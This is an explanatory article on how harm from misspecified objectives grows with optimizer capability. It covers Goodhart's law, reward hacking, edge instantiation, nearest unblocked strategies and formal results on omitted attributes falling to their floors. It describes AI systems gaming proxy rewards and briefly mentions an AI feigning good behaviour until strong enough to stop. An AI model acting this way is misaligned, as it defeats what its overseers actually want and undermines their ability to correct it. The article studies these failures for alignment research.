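# How the damage from a misspecified objective grows with optimizer capability

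## What are a misspecified objective and a more capable optimizer?

An optimizer is any process that searches possible actions for ones that score well on an objective. The people who set the objective can rarely write down everything they care about, so they leave some things out and measure others badly. Many AI safety researchers expect the resulting harm to grow as the optimizer becomes more capable, though they disagree about how far, how fast and under what conditions.

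A video recommender is software that picks which clip a viewer sees next. Suppose its designers tell it to maximize watch-time, the total minutes people spend watching. Viewers like videos that hold their attention, but they also care about truth, variety, and how they feel after an evening of watching, none of which counts toward the recommender's score. A crude recommender that learns to show cooking videos to people who cook raises watch-time and pleases viewers. A much more capable one may find that a particular sequence of alarming half-truths keeps people watching until two in the morning.

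YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) described a system that ranked videos by clicks. The company compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. YouTube switched to time watched, which it considered a better sign of interest. This measure was also flawed, because people may watch something for longer and not feel good about it afterwards, as a YouTube representative conceded in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*. YouTube now lists survey responses, sharing, likes and dislikes among its signals, alongside clicks and watch time.

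Whether the company pursued viewing time at its users' expense is still being disputed in court. Japan Today's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, testified that the service is "not designed to maximize time" when a plaintiff's lawyer pressed him on an old company goal of a billion viewing hours a day. YouTube has since appealed the jury's verdict, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The watch-time recommender is therefore best taken as an illustration rather than a finding about YouTube.

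### True objective, proxy objective and policy

The *true objective* is what the designer or user actually wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The *proxy objective* is the one the system actually optimizes. In reinforcement learning, the method that trains an agent by rewarding what it does, researchers call it a proxy reward. For the recommender, the proxy is minutes watched and the true objective is whatever viewers would endorse on reflection. (Designers, advertisers and viewers may want different things, so one has to say whose objective counts as the true one.)

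A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions in each situation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. In the setup of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a designer has preferences over outcomes, and the agent receives a proxy that only approximates them. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and the environment turns that policy into an outcome.

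A proxy objective is *misspecified* if it ranks some outcomes differently from the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the same test. Doubling every score on a proxy does no harm, because the order stays the same. Here is an invented case in which the order changes:

| Feed | Minutes watched | Viewers' considered rating (0 to 10) |
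|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 20 | 3 |
| Clips about the viewer's hobbies | 40 | 7 |
| Alarming half-truths | 60 | 2 |

Hobby clips score higher than random clips on both watch-time and the viewers' rating. The feed of half-truths scores higher than hobby clips on watch-time but lower on the rating. A weak recommender that can produce only random clips or hobby clips maximizes watch-time by picking the hobby clips, which is also what viewers want. A stronger recommender with the same objective can also assemble the feed of half-truths, so it picks that. The objective is equally wrong in both cases, but the error does no harm until a system can reach an outcome that the proxy and the true objective rank differently.

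### Four ways to get an objective wrong

We can write the true objective as a weighted sum, $V = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_La_L$, where each $a_i$ is the amount of some attribute of the world and each $w_i$ is how much that attribute matters. Human values may not be a simple sum, but writing them this way makes the possible mistakes easy to see.

The designer may omit an attribute, sometimes deliberately because it is difficult to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case in which people care about $L$ attributes but the proxy depends on only $J < L$ of them. In its recommender example, advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are difficult to measure, and community well-being is extremely difficult. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and leave out the rest. Lerman (2026),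 in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders generally have this bias towards the observable, since clicks, views and viewing time disproportionately record quick reactions rather than considered judgments. She is arguing for a mechanism, and she grants that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains in dispute.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) train agents on deliberately faulty rewards. They describe three further errors and illustrate them with road traffic.

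*Misweighting* means the proxy contains the right attributes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. If the proxy gives acceleration too little weight, it underpenalizes emissions. Only the proportions matter, because multiplying all the weights by ten would not change how the proxy ranks outcomes.

An *ontological* error means that the proxy captures the right concept through the wrong quantity. Congestion could mean long average commutes or low average speed, and these similar-sounding measures can disagree. If two cars each drive ten kilometres at 60 km/h, their average speed is 60 km/h and their average journey takes 10 minutes. If one instead travels at 120 km/h and the other at 10 km/h, the average speed rises to 65 km/h, but the average journey lengthens to 32.5 minutes. An optimizer with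 average speed as its objective would choose the second arrangement.

In a *scope* error, the proxy covers only part of the domain. A city that can't afford to monitor every road might monitor only the highways, and an optimizer could improve the score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

These categories overlap. Pan and colleagues have no separate class for omission, and they classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error. It could also be called misweighting, with a weight of zero. Omission still deserves its own category because an optimizer gains nothing by preserving an attribute with zero weight, but gains something if the weight is even slightly positive. A single objective can also contain all of these errors. The watch-time recommender's objective omits truth, uses minutes to measure enjoyment, and stops counting when the viewer closes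 the app. Adding a satisfaction survey with a tiny weight would introduce misweighting as well.

### Capability and optimization pressure

*Optimizer capability* is how large a range of outcomes or policies a system can find and carry out. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a given system is pushed towards a high proxy score. A recommender that can send notifications and generate its own videos is more capable than one that can only reorder an existing list. Designers can apply light pressure to either system, for example by halting its training after a week or penalizing any feed that strays far from a chronological one, or heavy pressure by training it without such limits.

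Pan and colleagues use the phrase "optimization power" for the effective search space of policies that an agent has access to, and they take model size, training steps, available actions and available observations to determine it. Work on language models relies more on the number of samples and on KL divergence. These measures fall on different sides of the distinction:

| Measure | What a researcher varies | What it mainly reflects |
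|---|---|---|
| Model size | Width and depth of the neural network | Capability |
| Precision of action | How finely an agent can set, say, a car's acceleration | Capability |
| Quality of observation | How much the agent can tell about its surroundings, and how accurately | Capability |
| Training steps | How long training on the proxy continues | Pressure, and often capability too |
| Number of samples | How many outputs compete before the best one wins | Pressure |
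| KL divergence | How far the policy may move from where it started | Pressure |

None of these measures tracks capability exactly. Larger models do not always make more capable agents, as Pan and colleagues themselves point out. A longer training run pushes the agent harder towards the proxy and may also teach it new skills, so the number of training steps does not isolate capability.

Sampling is the simplest form of pressure. In *best-of-n*, a model draws $n$ outputs and the designer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself never changes, so its capability stays fixed while $n$ rises. *KL divergence* measures how far an optimized policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$ it is

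$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the sum runs over possible outputs $y$. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it for best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. A thousand samples thus give about 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and 60,000 samples only about 10. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat KL divergence as a budget: the designer fixes a maximum, and the policy must do the best it can on the proxy within it.

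KL divergence is a reasonable measure of optimization pressure within one method, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods. A policy can drift far in directions unrelated to reward, which raises the divergence without affecting reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

Writers often conflate capability with optimization pressure. In a discussion of limiting capabilities, Marklund and colleagues introduce a parameter $\lambda$ that they interpret as optimization pressure. A low $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to policies that someone could have chosen without knowing the environment. But their formula leaves the agent's knowledge of the environment and its set of available policies unchanged, so $\lambda$ sets pressure, not capability. The difference matters in practice because a designer who learns that extra pressure does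 harm can stop sooner with the same system, whereas if the harm comes with larger systems, a stopping point that worked for a small one may be no guide.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and overoptimization

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. Karwowski and colleagues quote the 1984 wording, in which a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

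School exams are an example of a misspecified objective. Scores track knowledge well enough until passing matters so much that some students cheat. Then a score can rise without any gain in understanding.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, but this leaves open what "poor" is relative to. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if its true reward falls below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving.

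*Overoptimization* is the stage at which further gains in proxy score lower the true score, so it is measured against an earlier point in the same process rather than against the base policy. In the invented ratings, the base policy of random clips scores 3. If continued optimization raises viewers' rating to 7 and then lowers it to 5, the designers have overoptimized, but viewers are still better off than at the start, so no reward hacking has occurred by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. A fall to 2 would count as reward hacking.

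### Four claims about the damage

Goodhart's law specifies no rate, no size and no floor, and people have read quite different predictions into it. Let $x$ stand for capability or for pressure, $P(x)$ for the proxy score a system achieves at that level, and $V(x)$ for the true score. Then there are at least four things one might claim:

1. **The gap widens.** $P(x) - V(x)$ grows as $x$ grows.
2. **True value eventually falls.** Beyond some level of $x$, further increases lower $V(x)$.
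3. **True value falls without limit.** However low a level one names, some $x$ takes $V(x)$ below it.
4. **True value falls suddenly.** $V(x)$ drops steeply over a narrow range of $x$. This is a *sharp transition*; Pan and colleagues call it a phase transition when a qualitative change of behaviour comes with the drop.

The gap between the proxy score and the true score can widen while the true score steadily improves. If each step raises the proxy score by ten points and the true score by one, the gap keeps growing, but people are better off after every step. Gaining less than the proxy score suggested is disappointing, but it isn't damage.

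There may also be a limit to how far performance can fall. Viewers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, for example, cannot go below 0. Marklund and colleagues assume that true reward always lies between −1 and 1 and define catastrophe as performance below a threshold, so a loss can be catastrophic in their sense without being unlimited. How suddenly performance falls is separate from how far it can fall. A rating that drops from 7 to 5 after one small upgrade has fallen suddenly but not very far, while a slow decline with no lower limit gives plenty of warning.

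Some of the claims imply others. If true value falls without limit, it must fall at some point, and if it falls while the proxy score rises, the gap between them must widen over that stretch. But the gap can also widen without true value falling, and true value can fall by only a limited amount.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To show that the gap widens, a researcher has to put both scores on a common scale, but minutes watched and viewer satisfaction have no natural one, and changing the proxy's units alone changes the size of the gap. To show that true value falls, a researcher needs only the true score at several levels of $x$, but designers could not measure that score. Experimenters therefore use a substitute. In a simulator, they write down a true reward and withhold it from the agent. With language models, Gao and colleagues use a *gold reward model*, a large model whose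 scores stand in for the true objective.

No experiment can show that the true score falls without limit, because every experiment stops somewhere. That claim rests on an argument about whether the neglected attributes have a lower bound and whether the optimizer can push them towards it. Experiments can test whether the fall is sudden, but only with closely spaced measurements. If one model does well and another a hundred times larger does badly, the true score might have fallen suddenly or gradually between those two sizes. A result for any of the claims under rising pressure does not settle the same claim under rising capability.

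## Why does strong optimization favour extreme solutions?

A faulty objective does no harm until the optimizer can reach an option that the objective overrates, such as the feed of alarming half-truths. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argued that a strong optimizer would tend to choose such options even if they are rare.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, argues that on many classes of problems, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the space of possible solutions. If a designer wants some outcome X and writes a function that sounds as though it should favour X, the function's maximum may be a very unnatural instance of X, or not X at all. The entry calls this tendency *edge instantiation*.

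Arbital's first example is Bill Hibbard's suggestion that AIs could learn to recognize smiles from pictures and be given the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. If the AI has an amount of matter $M$ and uses $s$ on each face, it can make $N = M/s$ faces, so it gets the largest $N$ by making $s$ as small as possible. Nobody wanted small faces, but the objective doesn't mention size. According to Arbital, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general point that an optimizer that maximizes some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

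Yudkowsky claims that a search for the highest score systematically favours odd examples of a smile over ordinary ones. Vague instructions alone would not have this effect, because an AI that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would sometimes pick something odd and sometimes something ordinary.

Edge instantiation belongs to a wider family of failures, for which the broadest term is *perverse instantiation*. Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for cases where a system achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers would hate. John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of making people smile. The programmers imagine it telling jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin.

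An *unforeseen maximum* is a perverse instantiation that occurs when the programmer compares the options that come to mind, sees that the best-scoring one is pleasant, and misses another that scores higher and is much worse. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize gains in how well it can compress its sensory data. He expected it to do science and make art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that it would score higher by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress enormously. Edge instantiation adds the prediction that the missed option will lie at an extreme.

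Arbital explicitly states the argument's two premises. The first is that intelligence alone does not make a system care what its designers meant. The second is that human values are complicated. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme solution would be what people wanted. For example, a chess program can search arbitrarily hard for a winning move without this problem because the rules define winning completely.

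### How a wider search brings out the error

Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why the problem grows with capability, under the label "more options, more problems". In its example, a young AI with the goal of making people smile has few options and can succeed only by doing its tasks well. Once it controls some simple robots, it discovers that it can tickle people, and the programmers alter its goal to rule that out. Later it understands people well enough to consider giving them heroin. Both problems appeared because the AI had gained more options, not because the programmers had changed its goal.

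Let $\Pi_1$ be the narrow set of policies available to the weak system and $\Pi_2$ a wider set that contains it. Let $U$ be the AI's objective and $V$ people's true values, with zero set at the value of never switching the AI on. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the policies that score highest on $U$ in each set. In simplified form, the bad case is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 > \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2].$$

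The system was useful while it was weak, but now that it is strong it does more harm than good. This can happen without deception. Arbital treats as a separate problem the case of an AI that deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough to stop.

Adding options can never lower the best available score on $U$, so a system that always finds the best option does at least as well on its own objective as before. But this implies nothing about $V$. The new highest-scoring option might please people even more, as hobby clips did compared with the random clips that were all the recommender could show before. The inequality describes a possible outcome, and the edge argument is meant to give reasons to expect it. That outcome would be an example of the second of the four claims, that true value eventually falls. The inequality doesn't determine how far below zero $V$ falls or how abruptly.

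The tendency of strong optimization to favour extreme solutions is a reason to distrust early tests. Arbital compares observing a weak system to drawing from one barrel, and observing a strong system to drawing from another. Good draws from the first barrel don't guarantee good draws from the second, though they may still be informative if the barrels are alike.

### A corner and a peak

Linear programming shows why a maximum should lie at an edge. A linear programme maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* offers a small one, in which the aim is to feed somebody as cheaply as possible on three foods:

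| Food | Cost per serving (cents) | Vitamin A | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 18 | 107 | 72 |
| Milk | 23 | 500 | 121 |
| Wheat bread | 5 | 0 | 65 |

The diet must supply between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A. The problem is to minimize $18c + 23m + 5b$ within those bounds, where $c$, $m$ and $b$ are the numbers of servings of corn, milk and bread. There is no limit on servings.

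About 0.21 servings of milk and 0.71 servings of bread supply the same vitamin A and calories as one serving of corn. They cost 8.5 cents, which is 9.5 cents less than the corn. Every swap saves the same amount, so the optimizer keeps swapping until no corn is left. It then buys exactly enough milk to meet the vitamin A minimum (10 servings) and exactly enough bread to reach 2,000 calories (about 12.2 servings), for a total of 2.91 dollars. This solution is a corner of the permitted region, with corn at zero and both vitamin A and calories at their minimums.

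In this setting the edge claim is a theorem. If a linear programme with non-negative quantities has an optimum, at least one optimum is a corner. In a larger example from 1945, the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days finding the exact answer in 1947, using his newly invented simplex method. The cheapest diet cost 39.69 dollars a year. With nine requirements, a corner contains at most nine foods, so the solution left out at least 68 of the 77.

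The low-cost diets that dietitians recommended at the time cost two or three times as much as Stigler's. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes Stigler's explanation that dietitians took account of palatability, variety and the prestige of various foods. His own objective left all of these out.

Now give the same household a different objective over the same foods. Suppose it wants to maximize enjoyment, and that its enjoyment is

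$$E = 100 - (c-8)^2 - (m-9)^2 - (b-7)^2.$$

This function is concave, which means that each further step in one direction gains less than the last and may eventually lower the score. Its peak is at 8 servings of corn, 9 of milk and 7 of bread. That diet supplies 2,120 calories and 5,356 units of vitamin A, so it lies strictly inside every limit. It costs $3.86 and scores 100, whereas the cheapest diet scores about 8.

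The edge argument fails here, because more capability helps an optimizer reach the peak but doesn't change its choice after that. Even if the household could buy a thousand servings of anything, it would still choose 8, 9 and 7.

A concave objective can still have its optimum on the boundary. If the household's ideal were 20 servings of each food, the calorie limit would rule that diet out, and the best permitted diet would lie on the boundary again. An optimizer goes to the edge when the score keeps rising in some direction all the way to the limit, which can happen with curved objectives as well as straight ones. The smile count $M/s$ is curved, yet it keeps rising as faces shrink to the smallest possible size. A peak also prevents extremes only in the quantities the formula includes. $E$ doesn't include the cook's time, so if ten hours of cooking a day brought the servings slightly closer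 to the ideal numbers, this optimizer would spend the ten hours.

### Why patches are said to fail

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that forbidding a bad solution after somebody notices it usually leads the optimizer to a similar one. If an optimizer ranks option $X$ highest and the designers add a penalty that rules out $X$, the next-best option may be a close relative $X'$ that narrowly avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the forbidden behaviour probably scored well to begin with. Its near neighbours are likely to share whatever made it score well.

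Dantzig went through such a chain himself in the early 1950s, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He wrote his diet as a linear programme with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because he disliked feeling hungry, he maximized fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever came out.

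The first menu looked odd but possible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so every extra gallon added to the fullness score. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it.

The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig dissolved four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it, and Dantzig then capped the cubes at three a day.

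The third menu contained two pounds of bran a day, and Anne predicted that he wouldn't make it to the hospital, so he put an upper bound on bran. The fourth menu was nearly the same, but two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran because the two had similar nutritional contents. Anne then borrowed some good ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Each of the three patches removed the extreme it targeted, and each time the maximum moved to another extreme. Only the last move, from bran to molasses, was to a similar solution. The vinegar came from a wrong number in the data, whereas the excess salt came from omitting an attribute that everybody thought too obvious to write down. But the menus grew less absurd as the patches accumulated, and with a fixed list of about 500 foods, Dantzig could in principle have kept patching until every food had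 a sensible limit. His story is good evidence that patching one extreme exposes another, but weaker evidence that patching never ends.

Arbital's argument for the stronger conclusion relies on the AI becoming more capable. In its hypothetical example, programmers penalize an AI for giving people heroin to make them happy. The AI becomes slightly smarter and turns to cocaine, so the programmers penalize every drug on the official schedule. When the AI becomes smarter again, it starts planning research into a new drug that isn't on the schedule. Each patch works only until the AI is capable enough to find options the patch doesn't cover.

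Arbital names three conditions under which a system will replace a forbidden solution with a similar one. The system must be searching for whatever serves its goal, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar solutions, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. The real world arguably does. When a new law bans a profitable practice, people often find a similar one that the law doesn't quite cover, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to hypothetical AI systems.

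### Objections and replies

Arbital calls edge instantiation a "hypothesized" problem, and no theorem supports the claim that the best solution is extreme in "many classes of problems". The claim is true of linear programmes but false of objectives with a peak the optimizer can reach. Most goals people would give an AI fit neither description neatly, and nobody has counted how often their maxima are extreme. There is a plausible mechanism, though, because attributes compete for matter, time and money. If an optimizer can score higher by taking resources from something its objective omits, nothing in the objective limits how much it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this, in which omitted attributes fall to their minimum under certain conditions.

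A second criticism is that real systems do not maximize anything so thoroughly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that full utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of if-then rules. It could tidy a house reliably, but she sees no reason to expect it to find "new and strange routes" to tidiness, because nothing in it searches for them. She adds that if strong maximizers are hard to use safely, customers have a reason to buy something milder, though she concedes that they would probably still buy more than is good for society, since some of the damage would fall on other people. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader cites the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people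 *satisfice*, meaning they stop looking once they find an answer that is good enough.

An AI can favour extreme solutions even when its objective has a maximum score, because it can keep raising the probability of reaching that maximum. In an example from Arbital, the objective is worth 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so a fifth bucket earns nothing. An AI that maximizes its expected score can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

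The designer could instead build a satisficer, a system that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Arbital replies that flooding the room also passes this test, so the system may choose it if another stage of its planning favours that plan, perhaps because it takes up less disk space. This second reply is weaker than the first, because it shows only that a satisficer may choose an extreme, whereas the original argument was that a search tends to find extremes. Writing for IEET about similar exchanges in Bostrom's book, Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of them, because it is hard to say which far-fetched possibilities deserve weight when the subject is a very advanced AI.

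Even an imperfect search can get close enough to a corner to cause trouble. Stigler had no exact method for finding the cheapest diet and worked by trial and elimination, but he reached 39.93 dollars, within 1% of the true minimum. He wrote of such diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone". He also noted, as Conversable Economist reports, that a slightly higher budget would buy far more variety. Accepting a somewhat worse score can therefore recover much of what the objective left out, provided that something steers the choice towards ordinary options. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better-scoring options instead of taking the best, rely on ordinary options being common among them.

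The criticism most relevant to current AI is that Yudkowsky framed the argument around hand-written objectives, while modern systems learn theirs from data. A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize X with a list of exceptions, because the plan looks obviously doomed. The page's author answered that advanced systems would probably still maximize something over a rich space of options.

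Grace compares human values to faces. Faces could be called "fragile" in the way Yudkowsky says values are, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Grace suggests that an AI that learned human values as well as these generators learned faces might carry out those values better than she does.

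The diet problem gives her some support. A small error in a price often has no effect on the solution. If someone had recorded corn at 12 cents instead of 18, the cheapest diet would have been the same, because corn enters it only when its price is below about 8.5 cents. Leaving out an attribute is a much larger mistake than getting its weight slightly wrong.

Defenders of the edge argument reply that the analogy compares different tasks. An image generator learns to produce typical faces, while the edge argument concerns a system that searches for the image a learned judge of faces scores highest, which may look nothing like a photograph. Hibbard answered Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Bostrom's rejoinder to this kind of point, which IEET quotes, is that an AI may understand perfectly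 well what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. But Hibbard wanted the learned recognition to be the goal itself, so the AI's understanding of expressions would also determine what it pursued. His proposal therefore depends on whether a learned judge remains accurate on the strange inputs that a strong search would find, which a good record on ordinary faces does not establish.

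## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

In November 2014 the website Edge ran a debate about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Lanier (2014) had argued in *The Myth Of AI* that fears of a machine takeover recreate old religious ideas and distract people from more ordinary harms. Stuart Russell replied that the main worry is machines that make very good decisions by the standard of a badly specified objective, not machines that become conscious or evil.

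In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of $n$ variables, when its objective depends on only $k$ of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

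Russell's claim holds only if giving up some of an omitted variable makes room for more of a measured one. A thermostat's objective, for example, omits both the money in the owner's bank account and the colour of the walls. The thermostat will spend the owner's money by burning as much fuel as it takes to reach the set temperature, but it leaves the walls as they are because changing their colour wouldn't produce heat.

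Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built that link into their model of omitted attributes and worked out when the decline of those attributes makes people worse off without limit.

### A model in which attributes compete

In the model, a state of the world is a list $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ of the amounts of $L$ attributes that people value. The true objective is a utility function $U(s)$. It is continuous, so small changes in the state make only small changes in utility, and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better.

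The possible states are those with $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $C$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. No attribute can fall below its floor $b_i$.

As before, the designer's proxy $\tilde U$ depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. A robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) moves the world along a continuous path $s^{(t)}$ through possible states. In the long run, it drives the proxy to its highest possible value, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the robot as a black box.

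Most of the argument depends on $C$ increasing in every attribute, so that taking away a little of any attribute always leaves room for a little more of any other. The requirement on $U$ also matters, since it excludes the household whose enjoyment peaked at eight servings of corn and who were worse off with a ninth.

The model's assumption that the designer cannot list everything comes from the economics of incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares writing a reward function to drafting a contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance, but drafters fail to foresee some circumstances, decide that others aren't worth the effort, and leave out things that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. AI designers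 leave gaps for similar reasons, with unsolved learning problems in place of unverifiable terms.

Economists also found that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong incentives on those tasks may distort effort on the rest. The employer may then do better with weaker incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that, in AI too, focusing only on the measurable task may degrade the unmeasurable one. They add that human contracts rest on law and culture, which supply many of the missing terms. The robot in the model has no such source, because the proxy is its only connection to $U$.

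### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that strictly increases in each of its $J$ attributes. If the state of the world converges to some $s^*$, every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits ends at its floor, $s^*_k = b_k$.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that some omitted attribute $k$ ended above its floor. Lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Since $C$ strictly increases in every attribute, this frees some room, and the robot can use that room to raise a measured attribute $j$ by some small amount $\delta$. The new state is

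$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j,$$

where $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each attribute. The proxy ignores the loss of $k$ and counts the gain in $j$, so $s'$ has a higher proxy score than $s^*$. But the robot was supposed to have reached the highest score, so $s^*$ could not have been the final state.

The same kind of swap removed corn from the cheapest diet, but the argument here doesn't assume linearity. It also holds however carefully the designer weighted the attributes in the proxy. If the designer gets 99 attributes exactly right and forgets the hundredth, the hundredth will still fall to its minimum, provided the process converges.

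Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome may not be suboptimal even when an attribute is at its floor. If the law guarantees viewers a varied feed, for example, and they want no more variety than the law requires, a recommender that provides the legal minimum does them little harm. Theorem 1 supports Russell's prediction of extreme values, but it does not by itself show that the extremes are undesirable.

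### A recommender with four attributes

In the paper's recommender example, the proxy contains advertising revenue ($A$) and engagement quality ($B$) but omits content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$). Utility is the sum of all four, $U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D$. Viewers' attention and the space on the screen are finite, which the example represents by requiring that

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100.$$

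The system starts with a chronological or random feed, which has plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose its starting state is $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, which uses the whole budget of 100, and the robot raises the two measured attributes equally while lowering the other two equally.

| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
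| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well for a while because revenue and engagement quality started out very low, and raising them reduces diversity and well-being only slightly. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are equal. It then declines, slowly at first, and is back where it started by the time the proxy reaches 14. Over the last 0.14 of proxy score, utility falls by almost 1.9 more.

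The proxy and the true score both end at 14.1, when people are worse off than at any earlier point. The two are equal because none of what the proxy omits is left. Someone who monitored only the gap between them would have seen it shrink from 14 to 0 and might have concluded that the proxy was becoming more accurate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left people worse off than when they started. With the starting state used here and equal weights, every pair ends at a utility of 14.1. If the designers measure diversity and well-being, which are already at 7 each, utility falls from the outset instead of rising first.

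The size of the damage depends on how much the proxy omits and on the starting state. With $J$ equally weighted attributes in the proxy, utility ends at $10\sqrt{J}$, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. Three measured attributes therefore leave people slightly better off than they were at the start, when utility was 16, even though the fourth attribute has fallen to zero. If the recommender had started at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with most of the attention budget unused, the two-attribute proxy would also have raised utility, from 4 to 14.1.

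The loss stops when the omitted attributes reach zero because the constraint squares each attribute. Lowering diversity from 1 to 0 frees attention, but lowering it from 0 to $-1$ uses attention up again, since $(-1)^2 = 1$, so going below zero doesn't help an optimizer increase its objective. The model assumes that the constraint function increases with each attribute. This fails below zero, so the example satisfies the model's assumptions only if the attributes have floors at zero or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of their main theorem, which concerns unlimited loss. Utility does eventually fall in the example, but no possible state has a utility below $-20$.

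### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is *compact*, meaning that it contains its own boundary and fits inside a finite box. The set always contains its boundary because $U$ and $C$ are continuous, so the remaining requirement is that it fits inside a finite box. This means that, however low $u$ is, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has utility below $u$.

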